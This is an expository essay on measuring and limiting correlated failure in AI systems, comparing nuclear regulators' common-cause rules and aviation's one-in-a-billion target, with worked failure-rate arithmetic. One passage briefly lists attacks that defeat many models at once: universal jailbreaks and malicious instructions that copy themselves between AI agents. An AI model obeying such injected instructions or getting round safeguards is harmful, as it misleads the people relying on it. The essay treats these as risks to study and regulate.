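# Setting numerical limits on correlated failure in AI systems

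## What correlated failure is and how it is counted

Correlated failure occurs when two or more systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Designers of reactors and aircraft have long worried about it because they rely on backups, and a backup is little use if it fails along with the system it backs up. Users of artificial intelligence now rely on backups too. A company may have one language model answer its customers and another check the answers, and a bank may buy from two AI suppliers in case one has an outage. An insurer may cover a thousand businesses on the assumption that their AI systems will not all go wrong in the same week. A regulator who wanted to cap the risk would need a way to measure it. Several measures are available, and one can rise while another falls.

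The term "correlated failure" covers two different events. In layered failure, a system and its backup or checker fail on the same case, so the error gets through. For example, someone writing a letter types "form" instead of "from". The writer misses the mistake on rereading because the word looks right, and the spellchecker doesn't flag it because "form" is in the dictionary.

In fleet-wide failure, many deployments of the same or similar systems fail at once. In 2018 KFC restaurants across Britain closed for lack of chicken after the company moved its deliveries to a new depot. They all depended on that one depot, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the episode under single points of failure. The damage came from how many restaurants closed at once, as none was a backup for another.

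Both happen with AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) deals with layers. If several techniques for keeping AI systems safe all fail in the same circumstances, combining them adds little protection, so the paper recommends that researchers favour techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of the leading ones. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) looks at fleets from an insurer's perspective. If an update makes a model invent answers to some class of prompts, every company that deployed the model has the fault at the same time, even though no storm or other outside event triggered it.

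A remedy for layered failure can do nothing to prevent fleet-wide failure. Suppose a vendor pairs two models that almost never make the same mistake and sells the pair to every hospital in a country. Few errors get past both models, but a bad update from the vendor still reaches every hospital at once.

Some cases fall in between. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) considers a person who applies to many places that all judge applicants with the same model. The places are not each other's backups, but each gives the applicant another chance, and a shared error removes all of those chances at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm across a whole field raises the risk of such exclusion, and conclude that the practice is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg wrote one of the papers that those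 critics build on, in 2021.

### Where the correlation comes from

The most obvious source of correlated failure is a shared model. A small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one of them can spread to everything built on it. Shared training data can have a similar effect on models from different companies. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that the training data of the leading models overlaps heavily, and that models may come to learn from text written by other models.

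Shared suppliers are another source of correlated failure. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which separates "concentration risk" from "correlation risk". Concentration risk is dependence on a common provider. For example, two AI products from different vendors may run on the same cloud service and stop together. Correlation risk remains even when every provider is working, because systems with similar data and logic can make similar bad decisions. The report is based on 50 expert interviews and does not measure how often either occurs. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains that firms may not notice a shared dependency because no single firm can see how many others rely on the same model. Legal changes can also cause correlated losses. *Underwriting the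 Agent Economy* (2026) notes that a single court ruling widening liability for AI could increase losses across many otherwise unconnected policyholders.

Models can also fail together because they share inputs. If two models read the same false document before answering, they may well give the same false answer. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design for panels of language models that check one another's judgements, treats failure correlation as potentially high whenever panel members share a model family, a prompt template or a collection of retrieved documents, unless test data justify a lower estimate. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims independence, which seems right.

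Attackers cause correlated failures on purpose. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models), malicious instructions that copy themselves from one AI agent to the next, and flaws in the protocols that nearly all agents use to reach outside tools. Attackers look for cases where every safeguard fails, so a joint failure rate measured on ordinary traffic may not predict the rate under attack.

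The last source is the difficulty of the task, which can make systems fail together even if they share no component. The writer and the spellchecker had nothing in common, but "form" was a hard error for both to catch. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar effect in simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company, so buying from a second company would not have removed the correlation.

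### Three measures

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of cases on which systems A and B fail, and let $q$ be the share on which both fail. The joint failure rate is $q$ itself. If the two systems were independent, $q$ would equal $p_A p_B$. The coincidence ratio compares the observed rate with that prediction:

$$R = \frac{q}{p_A\,p_B}$$

The failure correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to failures:

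$$\rho = \frac{q - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

It is 0 when the systems are independent and 1 when they always fail together.

Take two systems that each fail on 1% of cases, with a failure correlation of 0.1. When both systems have the same failure rate $p$, the correlation formula rearranges to

$$q = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) = 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.0099 = 0.00109$$

If failures were independent, a million cases would include 100 joint failures on average. The actual number is 1,090, or 0.109% of cases, so the coincidence ratio is about 11.

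Now suppose the developers cut each system's failure rate to 0.1% and the correlation stays at 0.1. The joint failure rate falls to about 0.01%, or 101 cases in a million. If the failures were independent, only one case in a million would now be expected, so the coincidence ratio has risen to about 101. A regulator tracking the joint failure rate would see a tenfold improvement, one tracking the correlation would see no change, and one tracking the coincidence ratio would see the pair become nine times worse.

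All three figures are right, and the chance that B fails given that A has failed, $q/p_A$, explains how they fit together. It was 10.9% before the improvement and is 10.1% after it. The beta factor in nuclear engineering is closely related to this fraction. The backup still catches about nine in ten of the main system's errors, but fewer errors reach it, so fewer get through. The coincidence ratio has risen sharply because an independent backup with a 0.1% failure rate would have caught 999 in 1,000 of those errors, far more than this one does.

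The measures can also disagree in a more dangerous direction. An operator might replace the original pair with two systems that are less alike but also less accurate, each failing on 2% of cases, with a correlation of 0.05 between their failures.

| Pair | Each fails on | Failure correlation | Both fail on | Coincidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 0.1 | 0.109% | 10.9 |
| Improved | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.0101% | 101 |
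| Less alike, less accurate | 2% | 0.05 | 0.138% | 3.45 |

The replacement halves the correlation and cuts the ratio by two thirds, but lets more errors through. A cap on either measure alone would favor the replacement. For layered failure, the joint failure rate is therefore the measure closest to the harm, and the other two help explain that rate.

They also depend on the mix of cases. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and two systems each fail on a tenth of the hard cases, independently of each other, and never on the easy ones. Each then fails on 1% of all cases, and both fail on 0.1%, ten times what independence would predict over the whole set. The failure correlation is 0.09, nearly matching the original pair in the table, and difficulty is its only cause. A tester who used only the hard cases would measure a correlation of zero.

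With three or more systems, pairwise figures are not enough to describe correlated failure. For example, three systems could each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 20 wrong, with every pair wrong together on 10. In one case, all three get the same 10 questions wrong, and each fails alone on 10 others. In another, no question is missed by all three, and each pair shares a different set of 10 errors. The pairwise correlation is about 0.49 in both cases, but the joint failure rate is 1% in the first and zero in the second. A majority vote does worse in the second case, with 30 wrong answers compared with 10 in the first.

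Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general point and measured the gap on 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

Correlation between failures can make a system more reliable when its task needs every step to succeed. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example of an automated task with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. Both steps fail on 1.67% of runs, 6.7 times the rate expected if they failed independently. That would be alarming if one step were the other's backup. But when the task needs both steps to succeed, the correlation lowers the chance that at least one fails from 9.75% to 8.33%, because more of the failures occur in the same runs.

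Fleets need different arithmetic again. If 1,000 deployments each fail on 1% of days, then on average ten fail per day, whatever the correlation. What correlation changes is the spread. For $N$ deployments with the same failure rate and the same correlation between every pair, the standard deviation of the daily count is

$$\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 deployments and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the number of failures per day is about 3, so the count varies little from day to day. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. At a correlation of 1, all 1,000 deployments fail together on an average of 1 day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The joint failure rate is a poor measure for this fleet because it counts only the days when all 1,000 fail and ignores a day when 900 do. A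 more sensible limit would specify a share of the fleet and a length of time, such as a tenth of deployments down within the same hour.

### What a limit has to specify

A limit needs more than a figure such as "0.1%" and the name of a measure, and the same name can refer to different measures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses "joint failure" for the chance that both models are wrong given that at least one is. By that definition, the original pair in the table has a joint failure rate of 5.8%, not 0.109%. Besides the measure and the number, a rule has to specify five other things.

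- **What counts as failure.** A wrong answer, a late answer and a refusal may all be failures, or only some of them. Two models can also be wrong in different ways, and a checker that compares their answers would notice the difference.
- **Which systems.** The rule has to identify the versions and how they work together, because a backup, a vote and a chain of steps respond differently to the same correlation.
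- **Which cases.** Even the form of a question matters. When Chen put a set of graduate-level science questions to the models without multiple-choice options, every model failed together on 12.7% of them, and Chen traces the effect to the format, not the subject.
- **Over what period.** A monthly average can hide one very bad hour.
- **What follows a breach.** The consequence might be a report, a repair by a deadline, or withdrawal of the system.

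European law already has a threshold, on another subject, that specifies most of these details. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the EU's Digital Services Act applies its heaviest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the Union. The threshold has a defined unit, territory and averaging period, and companies that meet it must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services.

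### The rules in late 2026

A search of AI rules in late 2026, which did not reach every jurisdiction, found no numerical limit on correlated failure. Officials are aware of the risk. A review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned in July that shared models could produce herding and common points of failure (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU's AI Act and British rules on online content, data protection and financial services. It names correlated behaviour among AI agents and dependence on a few suppliers as new systemic risks, and the responses it describes are stress tests and governance duties for suppliers. The AI Act's number for systemic risk is based on computing power. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.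 This is a proxy threshold, a limit on something easy to measure that stands in for the risk, and it does not measure whether two models fail together.

Design diversity means doing one job in deliberately different ways so that a single flaw does not defeat every version. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes the approach to design diversity in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions. The suggestions include using separate teams and different training data, labelling rules and sensors. The list gives no figure for how much diversity is enough.

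Academics have gone further, in theory. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) derives a cap on the size of each trading position that halves when the correlation between strategies doubles. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) argues against any fixed cap and for a threshold on the similarity of funds' models that tightens as economic conditions worsen. It also warns that if regulators publish a standard risk model and require every firm to measure itself against it, firms may converge on that model and make the correlated errors the rule was meant to prevent.

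## How two nuclear regulators limit common-cause failure

A nuclear reactor has protection systems that shut it down and keep it cool when something goes wrong. Designers duplicate the important parts so that one broken sensor or valve does not leave the reactor unprotected. But a fire, a maintenance mistake or a software fault can disable all the duplicates together, which engineers call common-cause failure. Duplicates therefore help less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Common-cause failure is a form of layered failure, since the duplicates back each other up.

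Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the reliability that an operator may claim for duplicated equipment. Since 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has told applicants who want digital protection systems to assume that a common-cause failure happens and to show that the plant could cope.

### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify common-cause failure. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the fraction of a component's failures that also affect its redundant partners. The model treats all other failures as independent.

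For example, a plant might have two valves, either of which can do the job alone. Each fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a time when a safety system has to act. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 demand in a million. With a beta factor of 5%, the calculation is as follows.

1. Shared failures are 5% of 0.001, or 0.00005. Whenever one occurs, both valves fail.
2. The other 95%, or 0.00095, strike each valve separately. By coincidence, both valves fail this way on 0.00095 × 0.00095 of demands, or about 0.0000009.
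3. The sum is the joint failure rate of the pair.

$$q \approx \beta p + [(1-\beta)p]^2 = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 \approx 0.000051$$

The pair therefore fails on about 1 demand in 20,000, roughly fifty times as often as it would if the valves failed independently. The shared cause accounts for 98% of those failures. A third valve would make almost no difference, because it reduces only the chance of independent failures coinciding, which is already tiny. In this model, adding valves cannot bring the probability of failure below $\beta p$, the probability of a shared failure.

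When failures are rare, beta is almost the same as the failure correlation, here 0.05, and is an equally poor target. If the manufacturer removed nine tenths of the valve's independent failures and none of the shared ones, the pair would become slightly more reliable. Yet beta would rise from 5% to 34%, because shared failures would make up a larger fraction of a smaller total.

Engineers get values of beta in two ways. One is a checklist, such as the one in an annex to Part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. A system earns points for features such as physical separation, diversity, simple design, staff training and control of the environment, and more points give a lower beta. Beta ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that make decisions, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. For the valves above, the checklist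 could therefore put the floor anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, a tenfold range that reflects engineering judgement because the points do.

The other way is to count failures in operating records. The alpha-factor method does this in more detail than a single beta allows, using separate fractions for events that affect two components, three components and so on. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton's *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* examines a version that also accounts for the causes of the failures. Both methods need records with enough failures to count.

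Neither way works well for software. Identical valves wear differently, but copies of a program contain the same faults and may receive the same inputs at the same moment. For such faults, beta is close to 100%, so a second copy adds almost no protection.

### Britain's cap on claims

Operators of British nuclear sites must write a safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe enough. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014, last revised January 2020) to help judge the safety case. The principles are mostly guidance, but operators have an underlying legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

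Under the principles, claims about common-cause failure should in general be no better than one failure per 100,000 demands. Suppose an operator has two components that each fail on 1 demand in 10,000, and a checklist gives a beta of 0.5%. The model predicts that both will fail together on about 1 demand in 2 million, but the operator could still claim only 1 in 100,000, a failure rate twenty times higher.

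ONR describes the figure as its judgement of the best limit that current data and methods could reasonably support for a simple system. It did not derive the limit from a measured failure rate. The cap applies to what an operator can show, and a real pair of components may well be more reliable. For complex or novel systems, or those facing a more severe threat, ONR suggests that a worse figure may be appropriate, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

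An operator can ask for a better figure than 1 in 100,000, but only in exceptional circumstances and with a strong case. ONR has in mind a case based on the continued accumulation of good data and better methods for analysing it. When common-cause failure prevents a system from reaching the reliability the plant needs, ONR expects at least two independent safety measures that differ in design and are physically separated.

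The reasoning is fuller in ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors. It sorts the causes of dependent failure into four types:

- shared functions, such as one power supply or one source of cooling water
- shared location, where a single leak or fire reaches everything
- shared characteristics, such as the same operating principle
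- shared human error, in design, manufacture, operation or maintenance

The guide gives the example of a site where poor inspection and maintenance let corrosion damage many safety systems, until people debated whether some would still work. Another example is the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which one event disrupted every safety system regardless of design or location. The guide also warns that equipment that looks different may contain parts from the same sub-supplier, which operators should avoid where reasonably practicable.

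The guide calls the limit a "cut-off" and typically places it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. It leaves the unit unclear, describing these figures as failures "per year" and "per demand" in the same phrase. The two units are equivalent only for a system that has to act once a year. If a system has to act ten times a year, 1 failure in 100,000 demands becomes 1 failure in 10,000 years.

### Stricter limits for computers

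ONR is more cautious about software. Its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) limits the claim for any single computer-based safety system to one failure in 10,000 demands at best, ten times worse than the best claim for simple equipment. Unless an operator can justify a better figure, it should claim no better than about 3 failures in every 10 demands.

To earn more credit, the operator must show "production excellence", meaning that the makers followed good practice from the first specification to the finished system. It must also provide "independent confidence-building", in which people outside the supplier's team examine the final product and how it was made. If they find many faults, this casts doubt on the whole production process, even after the supplier has corrected each one. The limits depend on how important the system is to safety.

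| Class of computer-based system | Claim ONR accepts initially | Best claim with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (most important) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Class 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Class 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

These figures are meant to be conservative, and the operator should be able to support them with 95% to 99% confidence. ONR recommends random testing under realistic conditions as part of the evidence, and about 46,000 tests without a failure would support the strongest claim. Testing is not enough on its own, however, because software fails when particular inputs reach a hidden fault, and complex systems have too many combinations of inputs to test them all.

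The guide also limits the credit operators can claim for combining many weak systems. Suppose three minor computer systems each stop a fault from developing seven times out of ten. Multiplying their failure rates gives about a 1 in 37 chance that the fault gets past all three. ONR allows operators to claim a combined failure rate no lower than about 1 in 10, because it is hard to tell whether the systems' software would fail together. A similar rule would make sense for AI products that pass each answer through several simple filters, where the developer multiplies the filters' miss rates to claim a very low combined rate.

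For the most serious accidents, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands is far too high. At Sizewell B, a power station on England's east coast, the protection as a whole had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10 million. The designers provided a primary system, typically rated at 1 failure in 1,000 demands, and a secondary one rated at 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives the required figure, but this is valid only if the systems fail independently. The operator's argument relied on the secondary system being simple hardware, without the complexity of a computer.

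That multiplication is very sensitive to any dependence between the two systems. If the secondary system failed 1% of the times the primary failed, instead of 0.01%, the combined failure rate would be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher than the requirement allows.

ONR says it "remains an open question despite significant research" whether multiplying the failure probabilities of two complex computer systems can be justified. Researchers have tested the idea by having separate teams write the same program. ONR currently expects a plant that needs a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 to have a simple hardware system as its second line of protection.

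ONR also allows for exceptions, and may accept two different computer systems after a case-by-case review. The operator has to examine all relevant technical issues, review precedents, obtain an independent assessment if the system is complex enough to warrant one, and keep up with later research. The exception depends on this process because there is no failure rate that anyone could check.

### The 2026 draft

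In 2026 ONR consulted on a new edition of its principles, about half as long as the current one. The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), keeps the reasoning behind the cap. Redundancy cannot protect against errors in design, software, manufacture or maintenance, so the possibility of common-cause failure limits overall reliability however many duplicates there are. But neither the draft principle on common-cause failure nor the one on programmable systems contains a number. ONR has removed the 1 in 100,000 figure from where it stood in the current edition, along with the wording on when an operator may do better.

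The two 2023 guides still contain figures. The guide on computers cites the old paragraph with the 1 in 100,000 figure as part of the basis for its own limit, and its next major review is due in December 2026. If ONR adopts the draft principle as written, inspectors will have to get a number from the guides. ONR could then update the number without revising the principles. It could also relax the number with less public attention, which is a reason to put the figure somewhere prominent.

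### The American policy of assuming the failure

In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-cause failure. Digital protection systems made the problem more serious, because identical software could run in every redundant channel. The NRC's staff proposed a policy in April 1993, in paper SECY-93-087 (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The commissioners approved a modified version that July.

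The 1993 policy required an applicant to work out, for each accident and disturbance in the plant's safety analysis, what would happen if a common-cause failure had struck the digital system. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of performing that function or another one that would protect the reactor. The applicant had to show that the same fault was unlikely to disable this alternative. The control room also needed displays and manual controls that did not depend on the digital system.

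The policy softened the assumption in two ways. The diverse means did not have to meet the full standards for safety equipment, as long as their quality was good enough for the job. The applicant could also analyze these failures under realistic conditions instead of the pessimistic ones usually used in reactor safety, because the commissioners considered the failures too unlikely to include in the normal design basis.

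NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the current guidance for the agency's reviewers, explains that the policy starts from consequences because traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, but engineers can work out their effects. The numerical limits therefore apply to the effects. If a common-cause failure coincides with a disturbance expected during the plant's life, the radiation release must not exceed 10% of the applicable dose guideline. For rarer accidents, the limit is the full guideline. Both cases also have conditions on keeping the barriers around the fuel and coolant intact.

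Applicants often meet the requirement with equipment they already have. Many plants have a separate system that shuts down the reactor if the main one fails to. An applicant can rely on it after showing that it would respond to the same events and does not share the digital system's weakness. Manual action by operators can also count if tests show that they can do the job reliably in the time available. Their switches should connect to the plant downstream of the computers, because a computer fault could otherwise block the manual command too.

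An applicant can show that a particular failure needs no further consideration either by building enough diversity into the digital system or by testing it. For testing, the NRC asks for every possible combination and sequence of inputs to be covered, along with every path through the logic. A very simple device might pass, but a language model could never be tested this fully because even a short prompt has more possible wordings than anyone could try.

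The NRC has also been wary of scoring diversity. In 2010 it published a method for calculating how much diversity a system contains, but in its current guidance it warns reviewers that nobody has benchmarked the method, so an applicant should not use it as the sole basis for claiming adequate diversity. Anyone proposing a diversity score for AI systems would face the same objection until they showed that systems with higher scores have fewer joint failures.

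### Industry's complaint and the 2023 policy

In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, Campbell (2022) argued for changing the policy. The NRC had written it when it had little experience of digital systems in reactors and few standards for designing them or developing their software. Campbell argued that three decades of work in aviation, car-making, chemicals and defence had dealt with these concerns, and that accepting only diversity as a solution made new systems more complex and expensive, which kept obsolete equipment in service.

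Campbell cited one utility's report that digital upgrades to feedwater and turbine controls had cut the associated emergency shutdowns by between 74% and 95%. This is good evidence that digital controls can be reliable, but it has little bearing on common-cause failure in a protection system. Feedwater and turbine controls run continuously, so their faults soon show up. But a protection system may go years without having to act, and a fault shared by all its channels can stay hidden for that long.

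Campbell's argument about requirements is stronger. Research on nuclear plant events had found that errors in the requirements, which state what a system should do, were the leading contributing factor. If engineers build two different systems from the same mistaken requirement, both will do the wrong thing and still pass tests against that requirement. Campbell proposed modern hazard analysis as a better way to find such errors. In trials, teams using it had found defects in real designs without knowing beforehand that they existed. These results are a good reason to use hazard analysis as well as diversity, but they do not show how many defects the analysis would miss.

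In August 2022, the NRC's staff proposed a compromise in SECY-22-0076. They agreed that digital design and risk analysis had matured enough for a more flexible policy. Under the proposal, applicants could argue that a common-cause failure posed too little risk to matter, or that measures other than diversity dealt with it. But there was still too little experience to be confident in any estimate of how often these failures happen, so for the most important systems the staff would not approve a numerical argument that good design had made the failure improbable.

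The commissioners approved the change, with edits, in May 2023. The staff had rejected the industry's request for more flexibility on the independent displays and controls in the control room. The commissioners' version, NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, lets an applicant propose an alternative if the plant's design is equally safe.

The 2024 guidance sets numerical thresholds for applying the policy, using two measures from reactor risk analysis. Core damage frequency is how often, on average, an accident would damage the reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency is how often an accident would release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby could be protected. NRC treats a common-cause failure as "not risk significant" if it adds less than 1 in a million per year to core damage frequency and less than 1 in 10 million per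 year to large early release frequency. The applicant must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and several layers of defence.

The applicant calculates the increase by comparing a plant where the common-cause failure never happens with one where it is certain. Suppose a digital system has to act once in 100 years on average. In the second calculation it always fails, so only the rest of the plant can prevent core damage. If the rest of the plant would fail 1 time in 100,000, the increase is 0.01 × 0.00001, or 1 in 10 million per year, which is within the limit. If it would fail 1 time in 1,000, the increase is 1 in 100,000 per year, which is ten times the limit.

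An applicant over the limit can still present evidence for other measures, but the greater the risk, the stronger that evidence must be. If it falls short, the plant needs a diverse means, as it did under the 1993 policy. The applicant may also use a probability of common-cause failure below 1, but the value must be conservative, and the applicant must show that the plant still has adequate layers of defence.

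The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to this too when the NRC consulted on the draft. It argued that assuming the failure is certain could skew the results, especially when combined with the cautious assumptions analysts already make about fires. In NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff disagreed and repeated that there was too little experience to quantify the probability. They softened another provision, however. The draft would have required independent confirmation that a hazard analysis was "correct and complete", while the final text calls for applicants to show that it is "sufficiently" so. The NRC announced the final version on 1 May 2024 in *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024).

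### A cap compared with an assumption

If the system that acts once in 100 years were a British computer of the highest class, its operator could claim that it fails on 1 demand in 10,000. The event would then go unprotected by that system about once in a million years. Under the American calculation the computer gets no credit, so the rest of the plant has to supply the same factor of 10,000 to keep the added risk below 1 in a million per year. The arithmetic is the same in this example, but the approaches differ on which equipment a regulator should trust.

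A cap is cheaper for the operator because a well-made computer receives credit for its reliability, but the capped figure may still be too generous. If an operator rates a computer at 1 failure in 10,000 demands and it fails on 1 in 1,000, every calculation that uses the claim is ten times too optimistic. Assuming that the computer will fail protects against that mistake. However, this approach requires a second means of protection that the plant may never need, and it gives an excellent digital system no more credit than a mediocre one.

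The American approach still depends on judgements about independence, because someone has to decide that the same fault is unlikely to disable the backup, such as the manual controls or the second shutdown system. An applicant also cannot analyse a shared dependency that nobody has noticed. In practice, the two regulators often ask for similar equipment. ONR wants simple hardware to back up a computer when the stakes are high enough, and the NRC wants a diverse backup for a digital system whose failure would matter.

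A regulator could apply the American approach to AI even before anyone has reliable failure rates. A hospital might have to show how it would keep patients safe if its model and the model that checks it were both wrong, or if both were unavailable for a day. The British approach would be useful when a developer multiplies two error rates to claim that only one answer in a million is wrong. The regulator could refuse to accept a claimed failure rate better than, say, 1 in 1,000 without direct evidence of how often both fail together.

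Both nuclear regulators set their limits for one plant at a time, so neither limit covers fleet-wide failure. If twenty reactors ran the same software and a fault disabled it in all of them on the same day, each reactor might still meet its own limit.

### What the operating data can support

The NRC refuses to quantify these failures because of a lack of experience, so more experience could in principle change its position. It sponsored a study of American records to find out whether analysts could estimate failure rates, including common-cause rates, from existing data (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026, *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*).

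The data come from two databases. The first holds the reports that plants must send the NRC about events significant for safety. Of 1,580 such reports from 2016 to 2023, 43 concerned digital systems, 23 involving hardware and 20 software. The digital share of all reports rose from 1.4% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2023. Digital failures also caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns. The second database, run by the industry, covers more routine problems and yielded 636 probable digital failures between 1997 and 2023.

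These records show processors locking up, communications failing and systems producing wrong outputs, and they show which plant systems such failures affect. An analyst can use them to decide which failures a risk model should include. Even for this purpose, the counts can mislead, because more than half of the 636 failures involved radiation monitors or the plant's general process computer, and many of their functions only monitor the plant or support other equipment.

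Analysts cannot calculate a failure rate from the records, which do not consistently show how many devices were in use, for how many hours, or how often they had to act. Twenty software failures would be alarming if the devices had to act 2,000 times, but reassuring if they had to act 20 million times. The records also mostly lack causes. In the industry database, Liu and colleagues found no known cause for 433 of 489 hardware-related failures (89%) and 109 of 178 software-related ones (61%). Without a cause, an analyst often cannot tell whether a failure could have affected the redundant devices too.

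An earlier study shows how easily such data could produce a false beta factor. Liu and colleagues report that Brookhaven National Laboratory found 97 relevant digital events in reports from 2005 to 2015, of which 18 (19%) were potential or confirmed common-cause failures. That percentage looks like a beta factor. But plants have to report events that are significant for safety, and a fault in one channel often isn't, because the other channels still work. A fault that disables every channel is much more likely to be reported. The 19% therefore probably overstates the true fraction, and there is no way to correct it from the reports.

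Liu and colleagues also separate two kinds of digital failure that a single beta would combine. In the first, redundant copies of a processor or program fail for the same reason. In the second, a single digital fault disables several different pumps, valves or displays because they all depend on it. They recommend modeling the second kind as an explicit dependency by tracing what is connected to what, which requires a good map of the plant but much less failure data.

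To supply the missing rates, they propose that plants identify each device, log its operating hours or demands, and consistently describe the cause of every failure. Dorman allowed for such evidence in 2022, saying that if experience ever made the probability credible, the staff would tell the commissioners before approving an argument that relied on it. Four years later, the probability still could not be estimated from nearly three decades of industry records, largely because nobody had consistently counted the times the equipment worked.

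## Aviation's one-in-a-billion target and the tests it would need

Airliner makers have a target that each of the worst kinds of failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. British regulators derived the figure from accident rates when they certified Concorde. Nobody could test a new system long enough to confirm that it meets the target, so certification also depends on rules about single failures, a disciplined development process and expert judgement.

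### How regulators derived the target

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, describes how the British Civil Aviation Authority reached the one-in-a-billion figure.

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. Systems should therefore cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
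3. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical. The authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \div 100 = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as losing all control of pitch, whatever combination of faults produced it. It is catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less severe conditions have looser limits.

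| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. It has kept the Concorde values because it considers the safety record of aircraft in service acceptable.

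The 10% share was a rough estimate and the 100 conditions were an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, they would cause one accident per million hours, which is the total accident rate the calculation started from. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would log 90 million hours. A single condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that fleet, but 100 such conditions would cause nine accidents on average. The FAA says the values are not goals for the accident rate. A regulator who borrowed the method for AI would need a list of the distinct ways a service could cause serious harm, because a limit on each one doesn't limit the total unless the regulator knows how many there are.

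### Single failures and shared causes

In addition to the one-in-a-billion target, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. The rule therefore bans common-cause failures that would be catastrophic.

Suppose two flight computers back each other up, losing both would be catastrophic, and 1% of their failures have a cause that disables both. Under the FAA's definition, the shared cause is a single failure, so the design is unacceptable however rare the applicant calculates that cause to be. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree simply would not happen, but applicants may not use probabilities to justify the exception.

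Applicants search for shared causes of failure by examining each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, and by studying outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres. They also look for mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every copy of a component.

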